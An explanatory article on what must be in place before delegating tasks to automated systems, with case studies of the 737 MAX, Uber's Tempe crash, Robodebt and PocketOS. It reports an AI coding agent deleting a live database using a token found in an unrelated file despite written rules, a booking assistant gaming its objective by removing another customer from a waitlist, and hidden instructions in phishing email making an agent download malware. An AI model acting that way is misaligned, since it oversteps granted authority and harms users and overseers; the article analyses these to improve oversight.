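# What must be in place before a task is delegated to an automated system

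## What does delegating a task to an automated system involve?

Delegating a task to an automated system means giving the system the task and the authority to carry it out, while a person or organisation stays answerable for the result. Pilots delegate when they engage an autopilot, and drivers when they let a car steer itself. Ships' officers, doctors and civil servants also delegate some of their work to machines, and companies have recently begun to delegate office work to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take their own actions to complete tasks with several steps. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examined delegation long before AI agents existed. A recurring problem in its literature is that a system can do a task well in tests and still be unsafe to delegate to, because nobody around it can follow what it is doing or stop it in time.

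Delegating a task to an automated system means giving it the authority to act and some discretion over how, while remaining answerable for the result. An insurance clerk who uses software to read an invoice and look up the policy, then pays the claim herself, is using a tool. If the office lets the system pay any claim under €500 on its own, it has delegated the task, even though the calculations may be identical. The system can now spend the office's money and might also determine which documents to accept as proof or when to ask the customer for a better photograph. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused will still complain to the insurer, and a regulator who wants an explanation will ask the insurer for it.

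In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (a cyber intelligence agency) and its foreign partners similarly distinguish generative AI, which makes text or images for people to use, from agentic AI, which plans and takes actions without requiring a person to step in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that an agent with less oversight has more room to misread what its user meant.

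Delegating a task can also mean leaving the choice of method to the system, as a case from August 2026 shows. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant asked to book gym classes reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user got the booking but had never explicitly approved the method. ASD (2026) used the incident to warn about specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

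### What moves and what stays

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Delegation in this sense requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and a way to establish trust between the parties. The paper normally excludes tasks simple enough for a subroutine.

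Accountability is the difficult part of that definition. If it passed to the system along with the authority, the insurer could blame its software whenever a claim went wrong. The paper discusses accountability largely for long chains in which one agent passes work to another. It proposes that each agent answer for the whole of the task it accepted, with a financial stake in escrow and liability running back up the contracts. But software has no money of its own, so a person or a firm funds the stake and loses it, and the chain still ends with people. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency starts with people, asking government agencies to assign human accountability for what an agent produces and to keep records that trace it back to the agent's actions.

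### Which features of a task matter

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven attributes of a task that affect how to delegate it. They include complexity, duration and cost. Resource requirements cover access to data and human skills as well as computing power. Uncertainty covers ambiguous inputs and the chance that the attempt fails. Constraints are the legal, ethical and operational limits on how the work may be done. Contextuality is the amount and sensitivity of the background information the task requires. A claim for spoiled food requires very little, whereas a claim for a long illness requires a medical history. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, as it does in the design of a logo.

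The remaining three do most of the work in deciding how much freedom a system should get.

Criticality is the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes badly. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions for routine work with low criticality and easily undone effects. In a hospital or a power grid, they would grant access only for the duration of the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also accept that some tasks are too small for these arrangements, because negotiating and checking would take more effort than the work is worth. A single €200 claim looks like such a task, but an office that rates criticality claim by claim will overlook the combined consequences of ten thousand claims handled by one system with the same flaw.

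Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. Mathematical proofs and some computer code can be checked automatically, so the person delegating needs little trust in whoever did the work. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. Under a rule called contract-first decomposition, the person delegates a task only if someone can check its outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until the available checks work for each piece.

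The rule works only partly in the claims office, where anyone can verify in seconds that the invoice date falls within the policy period, but nobody can verify that the freezer was full. Splitting the claim isolates the question about the freezer without making it easier to answer, so the office has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty or pay someone to investigate. The office is also more likely to hear about wrong refusals than overly generous payments, because customers complain about refusals and have little reason to report being overpaid.

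Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, while sending the email or deleting the database is not. In the DeepMind framework, reversibility determines what happens after a failure. If the failed step is reversible, the system may automatically give it to another agent. If it is irreversible and highly critical, the system must stop at once or pass the matter to a person.

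Insurance payments are only partly reversible. The office may be entitled to recover €180 from a customer, but doing so may cost more than €180. The office can make payments easier to reverse by having the system hold each one for a day before releasing it, since mistakes caught during that day cost almost nothing to correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed just under a million individual actions by agents built on the company's models. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73%, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy.

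### How far to automate each part

People have long described delegation as a series of levels. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) summarises the scale as running from fully manual work to a machine that completes the entire task. At the levels between, the machine suggests, recommends or decides, and the person decides, approves or vetoes. Carmakers and regulators use a later scale of the same kind for driving automation.

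A single scale of automation levels is a poor fit for most tasks because they have several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each.

The German insurer Allianz runs two automated claims systems that differ in whether a person decides every payment. One handles Australian claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven specialised AI agents prepare each claim in under five minutes, and a person then makes the payment decision. The other handles pet insurance in Germany, where fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's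 *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

| Function | Food spoilage claims, Australia | Fully automated pet claims, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Agents look up the customer's cover and the weather | Software reads the invoice that the customer uploads |
| Analysing it | Agents look for signs of fraud and work out the amount | AI models check details such as the date against the policy |
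| Deciding | A claims professional, working from a summary of the agents' findings | The system, which routes uncertain cases to a person |
| Acting | Payment follows the person's decision | The system pays simple claims within a few hours |

The two systems gather and analyse information in much the same way. They differ almost entirely in the decision, which is the function where research gives most reason for care. Reviewing earlier studies, Irons and colleagues found that automating the other three functions brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. A person who no longer decides tends to lose track of the situation, and is then unprepared to take over if the system fails. Irons and colleagues cite advice from Parasuraman's group to keep automation of both deciding and acting at low or moderate levels when the stakes are high.

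Allianz's German practice does not contradict that advice, because the fully automated claims are simple and small. It is harder to judge whether the practice works well, because both accounts come from the company and cover speed and volume rather than error rates. In its later account of the Australian system, Allianz also says it escalates possible rejections to experienced staff, so it is unclear whether a person still decides every approval.

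*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user may be an operator, who directs everything; a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences; an approver, who is involved only in specified risky steps; or an observer, who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has adopted these five levels.

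Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action. They also separate autonomy from the reach of an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while one with access to the web and the file system may check in constantly. The claims office therefore has to decide how often the system must ask and what it can access, and a good accuracy score isn't enough to decide either.

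These scales describe an arrangement better than they predict how people will behave in it. Irons and colleagues call levels of automation contentious, partly because they leave out how person and machine work together. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* that most of the research concerns people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies, and that its findings do not carry over directly to an office.

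### What the office needs once the system is accurate

Suppose the system agrees with experienced clerks on 99 of every 100 claims in the office's archive. At 2,000 claims a month, it would still get about 20 wrong, and the office can't tell from the accuracy figure which 20 or who would notice. Vu and colleagues, who reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, cite one finding that people's understanding of an automated system matters more in practice than the system's reliability. Engineers have begun to grade the human side of a technology separately, on a scale of human readiness levels.

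Considering what could go wrong in the claims office gives eight conditions to meet before delegating a task. The list is a synthesis made for this reference, not an established standard.

1. The task has bounds. The office writes down which claims the system may settle, by type and amount, and what falls outside. A storm that brings 5,000 claims in a weekend is arguably a different task from the same claims spread over a year, and someone should settle that question before the storm.

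2. The evidence comes from the intended setting. In the archive, clerks had already chased the missing invoices and thrown out the obvious frauds. Live claims arrive with blurred photographs, some of them from people who are learning what the system pays without question. Statistical rules for releasing a system help only if the trial claims resemble these.

3. People are able to intervene. Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not require approving every action, but being in a position to step in when it matters. For the office, that means a clerk who sees a doubtful payment before the money leaves and has time to look into it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control from management research and ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue. An office that cuts its claims team from twelve people to one has chosen an answer, whether or not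 anybody worked it out.

4. Trust is accurate. Clerks who think the system infallible will wave its mistakes through, and clerks who think it useless will redo every claim, so that the office pays for the work twice. Matching trust to actual performance, or trust calibration, takes effort. Allianz trains its Australian staff to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations.

5. The handover works. A clerk who receives a claim from the system needs to know what it has already checked and why it stopped. She also needs to remember how to settle a claim by hand, and Vu and colleagues warn that people lose knowledge of a process once a system runs it for them. Volume matters too, because a storm sends clerks the most difficult claims just when they have the least time.

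6. Permissions are limited. The system needs to read policies and send payments of up to €500. It does not need to change a customer's bank details. Honest error is only part of the reason. ASD and its partners describe how attackers can hide instructions in a phishing email, so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware. An invoice is also a document from a stranger.

7. A named owner has the power to stop the system. Vu and colleagues describe a usual division of labour in which a process manager watches the results and commissions changes, while software developers build the automation. Stopping it can fall between them, if the manager has the authority and only the developers have the switch. One person needs both, and a deputy needs them at weekends.

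8. Monitoring continues after launch, and people report incidents. Allianz uses dashboards that compare the AI's output with actual claim outcomes in order to catch deviations early. A dashboard will still miss things that staff notice. A clerk who quietly corrects a wrong amount has repaired one claim, and unless she reports it the owner will not find out about the next fifty.

Government guidance on AI agents includes some of the same conditions. In January 2026, Singapore announced what it called the first comprehensive guide for enterprises, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The guide, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to choose suitable uses first and then limit what each agent may do. ASD (2026) recommends that they deploy agents in small steps and only on low-risk tasks, with strict control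 of privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. The conditions on trust and handover come more from human factors research on cockpits and control rooms, where people have been taking over from machines for much longer.

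## What went wrong in documented cases of failed delegation?

Official inquiries have examined three failures of delegation in detail: the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. In a fourth case, from April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Nobody has held an inquiry into this case, and most of the evidence comes from the company's founder and its cloud provider, who disagreed in public.

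### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could bring the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor on the fuselage reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

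MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could force the aircraft's nose down, acted on the reading of one of two sensors, so a single bad sensor could set it off. In October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX, and it read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, MCAS forced the nose down on the next flight, to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain entered several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

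The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. The captain's control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of a stall and kept shaking, while other alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs the flight from the pilots' side. Retracting the flaps armed MCAS, which neither pilot knew existed. The captain had the flaps extended again, and leaving them out would have kept MCAS inactive, but one of the pilots retracted them. The captain then corrected the trim after each of 21 activations, apparently without mentioning it, and handed the controls to the first officer, who corrected too little. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

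Pulling back on the column did not help either. On a 737 this normally stops the motor that moves the stabiliser if a faulty autopilot is pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop the autopilot but not MCAS, and the pilots had no way to tell which of them was moving the stabiliser.

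On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after takeoff from Addis Ababa, and MCAS again forced the nose down. This crew had more guidance than the Lion Air crew, because after that crash the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The pilots used the switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Judging by the flight data, the switches were on again about half a minute before impact, and the crew briefly tried the electric trim. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing's silence about MCAS therefore explains the first crash better than the second.

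When certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. Its test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the fault would also produce. Boeing used these assumptions to rate the hazard "major", a grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how much protection the design needed. The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights where the fault occurred responded differently from one another, and that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

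Boeing had some warning that pilots might respond too slowly. Federal guidelines allowed a pilot four seconds to respond, but Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew about that test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, according to a passage from its report that AirInsight quotes. In 2013, an employee in the same role agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because Boeing feared that emphasising it would raise costs and lead to more certification work and training. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reports.

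The airlines and their crews have also been criticised. The House report describes allegations of poor maintenance at both companies, and notes that a Lion Air mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair actually showed another aircraft. Three of the four pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, while the Ethiopian first officer had 207. The NTSB stated that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Better flying might have saved either aircraft, but the one crew that coped with the fault had a third pilot to help, and the aircraft was certified to be flown by two.

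After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA agreed that the software needed changing, but judged the risk low enough that amending the manual would suffice in the meantime. An FAA office then began a review, and FAA managers were still reading its draft when the second aircraft crashed. The draft found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020).

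### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental driving system was driving a Volvo SUV at about 45 miles an hour on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, and take over in an emergency. Ahead of the car, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, some distance from the nearest crosswalk.

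The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's automated driving system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

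The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when it began. An alert sounded when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the system was set only to slow the car gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard for a crash it could no longer avoid. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

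The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it, including 26.5 seconds at one point on the same stretch of road during the first lap. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of such testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there.

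Uber trained the operators of its self-driving test cars for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. Uber's software could not anticipate jaywalkers, even though the company trained its operators to handle them, so the operators were the main protection against this hazard.

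Uber had been removing the other protections. It switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real car at a dummy on a closed course, and that car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

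Uber had also stopped putting two people in each car. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. A simpler tablet then allowed one person to do both jobs, so Uber could run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Besides taking notes, the second operator could also watch the road, and their presence would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

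A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore had good reason to think the ban was not working, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

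The NTSB calls the Uber safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they monitor a machine that seldom fails. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Streaming a show at work is also misconduct, and both explanations can be true. An employer that knows people are bad at monitoring machines can plan for such misconduct too.

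When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It removed the one-second pause. It also solved the radar problem by moving its own radars to another frequency, and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. The radar problem had been real, but Uber could have fixed it before testing at 45 miles an hour among pedestrians.

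### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong over several years. Centrelink, the national welfare agency, bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Its parent, the Department of Human Services, had long compared the earnings people declared with their tax office records. Robodebt began as a trial in 2015, and from 2016 an automated system did most of the work. If the records differed, the system wrote to the person asking for an explanation. If none came, or the person could not produce payslips, it spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

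Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Take a student who earns A$26,000 in a job from July to December, loses it, and claims benefits from January to June while truthfully declaring no income. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each. The student then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and to owe money as a result. People on benefits are particularly likely to have uneven earnings because many move in and out of casual work.

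The department had used averaging before, but compliance officers had examined discrepancies themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. The new scheme left most of that checking to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips that were several years old. According to figures widely reported at the time, the department went from about 20,000 such interventions a year to about 20,000 a week. The first letters did not give the phone number of the dedicated helpline. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked in 2017, the department had not modelled how many debts the method would overstate.

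The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, who led it, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that the scheme's method of averaging income did not fit the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet still said that the scheme needed no new legislation.

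While the scheme was running, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the department was raising debts people did not owe. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal against his rulings would have led to a public decision, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. In November 2019, after a case had reached the Federal Court, the government finally conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful and stopped raising debts that way.

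By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021. It had collected about A$750 million of that. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

Robodebt is an awkward example of automation failing, because the software's arithmetic was correct. The department had delegated a decision that the law did not allow it to make in that way, and a clerk applying the same rule by hand would have raised the same unlawful debts. Automation increased the number of those debts and removed the officers who might have telephoned an employer and found that the debt did not exist.

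### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. Crane described what happened next in a post about a day later, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

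By Crane's account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place. One command deleted everything in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

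When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its instructions. This reply, which much of the press coverage called a confession, is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. The instructions matter more, because a written ban on destructive commands was apparently in place and did not prevent the deletion. Crane writes that the rules the agent listed are consistent with Cursor's published ones and with his own project's. He concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

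Abdelwahab gives the provider's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, and confirms that the deletion took effect immediately and that the programming interface the agent used offered no way to undo it. A person deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

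Crane maintains that every Railway token had full powers. But Abdelwahab writes that customers could already choose tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, though the process, Abdelwahab admits, "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". It seems that PocketOS could have created a safer token but could very easily have missed the option. Even a narrower token might not have been enough, because the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not what it may do there. A token for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

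A later legal commentary on Mondaq lists four failures of control. Three are Crane's complaints about Railway, that credentials were too broad, there was no confirmation step, and backups were stored next to the live data. The fourth is that whoever set up the agent had not required a person to approve irreversible actions. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and he has reason to blame both, but his company had also given an agent unrestricted access to a machine with that token on it. The commentary wrongly calls the deletion command unauthenticated. Railway's system ran the command because it carried a valid token.

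Published reports conflict on how much data PocketOS lost. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) reported that significant gaps remained after a partial restore. Both follow Crane's first post, written when he had restored the three-month-old backup and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover more. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes that post and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, because Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The AI Incident Database also records that Railway helped to recover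 the data.

PocketOS recovered its data within days, so the later accounts are more accurate than the early reports of permanent loss, although the claim that every record was recovered comes from Railway itself. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers. The disruption went on that long partly because Crane did not know the off-site backups existed, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether it could restore anything.

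### The four cases against the eight conditions

The table compares the cases with the eight conditions for delegating a task. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be reversed.

| Condition | 737 MAX | Uber, Tempe | Robodebt | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The task has bounds | Partly: defined flight conditions, but one false reading could meet them | Partly: mapped routes, but no provision for jaywalkers on them | Missing: averaging applied to people with uneven earnings | Partly: a staging task, with nothing to keep the agent there |
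| 2. Evidence from the intended setting | Missing: simulator tests left out the accompanying alerts | Unclear: the drives were themselves the test | Missing: no estimate of overstated debts | Unknown |
| 3. People can intervene | Partly: the switches worked once a crew had found the cause | Partly: the controls worked, but nobody was watching | Missing: officers no longer checked most cases | Missing: nine seconds and no approval step |
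| 4. Trust is accurate | Missing: Lion Air's crew did not know of MCAS | Missing: little done against complacency | Missing: an estimate became a debt unless disproved | Missing: reliance on written rules |
| 5. The handover works | Missing: pilots took over amid conflicting alarms | Missing: alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Missing: recipients had to find old payslips | Missing: the agent did not stop and ask |
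| 6. Permissions are limited | Missing: repeated nose-down commands from one sensor | Partly: limits on speed and route, but Volvo's braking switched off | Missing: debts raised without a legal basis | Missing: a domain token could delete the database |
| 7. A named owner can stop it | Present, but used too late | Weak: no dedicated safety manager | Present, but unused for years | Present, but with no time to act |
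| 8. Monitoring and incident reports | Partly: a crew's fix went unreported | Missing: footage existed, few looked | Partly: staff and a tribunal gave warnings, without effect | Partly: noticed within minutes, after the loss |

Handover and trust are the only rows with the same answer in every case, but the handover answer covers very different situations. The pilots had too many signals, the safety operator had one that came far too late, and the welfare recipients got a letter. Ownership was less of a problem than one might expect, since in three of the cases somebody clearly had the authority to stop the system. The FAA could ground aircraft and did so after the second crash, and ministers could have ended Robodebt in any year. Naming an owner achieves little if warnings do not reach that person, or if stopping the system is expensive and the owner is reluctant to do it.

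### What four failures can and cannot show

These cases are well documented because they ended badly, so a table of them can't show how likely delegation is to fail, with or without the eight conditions. Suppose that 1,000 companies leave a powerful token where an agent can find it, and one of them loses its database. An investigator at that company can rightly call the token a cause, but can't tell how dangerous the practice is without data on the other 999. The table also leaves out organisations that met all eight conditions and failed anyway.

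Hindsight can also distort such a table, because anyone who fills it in knows how each case ended and may be tempted to mark a condition as missing once somebody has died. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX would have seemed to meet the condition "people can intervene", since a crew had just dealt with the fault and landed.

Relying on what people knew beforehand gives some protection against hindsight. Boeing had its ten-second test in 2012. Uber had caught 18 operators with their phones, and the Australian government had its lawyers' advice before the scheme began. Railway already considered deletion risky enough to give users of its website 48 hours to reconsider. But large organisations also have many warnings on file that came to nothing, and investigators naturally pick out the ones that came true.

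Some of these systems would have been defective however well the organisation was run. MCAS should not have depended on one sensor. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's previous locations whenever it reclassified her. Careful officers could have caught many of Robodebt's false debts, but averaging would still have been an unlawful basis for the rest. The table cannot show how much of each disaster was due to the defect and how much to the people and procedures around it. An accident often needs both, and then the division has no clear meaning.

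Some of these cases are stronger evidence than a list of missing conditions because they include a comparison in which one safeguard changes and most of the situation stays the same. The same Lion Air aircraft flew twice with the same faulty sensor, and the crew with an extra pilot free to think about the problem survived. Railway offered two ways to delete the same volume, one with a two-day delay and one with no delay. Volvo and Thatcham tested the car with the braking that Uber had switched off. None of these comparisons is a proper experiment. The two Lion Air crews differed in more than the number of pilots, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result of its simulation.

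These cases can also show that a particular kind of failure is possible and how it happens. In all four, someone relied on a check that nobody had properly tested. Boeing relied on pilots to react at once, Uber on an operator to keep watching, the department on welfare recipients to correct its arithmetic, and PocketOS on an agent to obey a written rule. Testing these checks would have taken little effort compared with the harm that followed. Boeing could have run the simulator with all the alarms on, and Uber could have watched a week of its own video. The department could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with the payslips. PocketOS could have left a harmless token in a test folder and checked whether the agent used it.

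## Why is the technology often ready before people and organisations are?

Engineers have long had a common scale for the maturity of a technology, but until 2021 they had no agreed scale for whether people could use it safely. The older scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), began at NASA in the 1970s and was formalised in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Its nine levels run from basic scientific principles to a system that has worked in real missions. A manager could report that a device had reached level 7 without saying anything about the crew who would operate it.

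The US Army designed the Stinger, a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile, to hit incoming aircraft 60% of the time, but Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* (2022) reports that soldiers would have managed only 30% with the original design. Firing it took 18 steps, and the Army had set no requirement that a soldier be able to carry it. The Army needed a figure for the missile and the soldier together, but the 60% covered only the missile.

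### Human readiness levels

In September 2021 the American National Standards Institute approved ANSI/HFES 400-2021, a standard written by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). It defines nine human readiness levels (HRLs), each corresponding to a TRL. The table shortens the wording of both scales, and its human column follows the list in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025).

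| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Basic principles of human behaviour and performance observed |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Human-centred concepts and guidelines defined |
| 3 | Critical functions proved in principle | Requirements for supporting the users established |
| 4 | Components validated in a laboratory | Design options compared through models and tests of single tasks |
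| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | Prototypes evaluated in realistic simulations of parts of the job |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Human side of the design complete, and demonstrated in a realistic simulation or the actual setting |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | Design tested there with representative users |
| 8 | Finished system qualified through tests | Design approved in real operations, with the finished system and representative users |
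| 9 | System proven in successful operations | System used successfully in the full range of conditions, with continued monitoring of people and system |

A draft of the standard, HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), illustrates the levels with software that dispatches emergency vehicles. At level 5, people who know the work try a prototype, first with few calls and then with many. By level 7, real call-centre and vehicle crews use the finished software while vehicles move through radio dead zones and the map shows some vehicles in the wrong place.

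The scale's name is slightly misleading, because an HRL rates how suitable a technology is for its users, not whether a particular operator is tired or unwell today. It also doesn't show that a particular buyer is ready to use the technology. An insurer that buys a claims system at level 9 still has to train its clerks and decide who may switch the system off.

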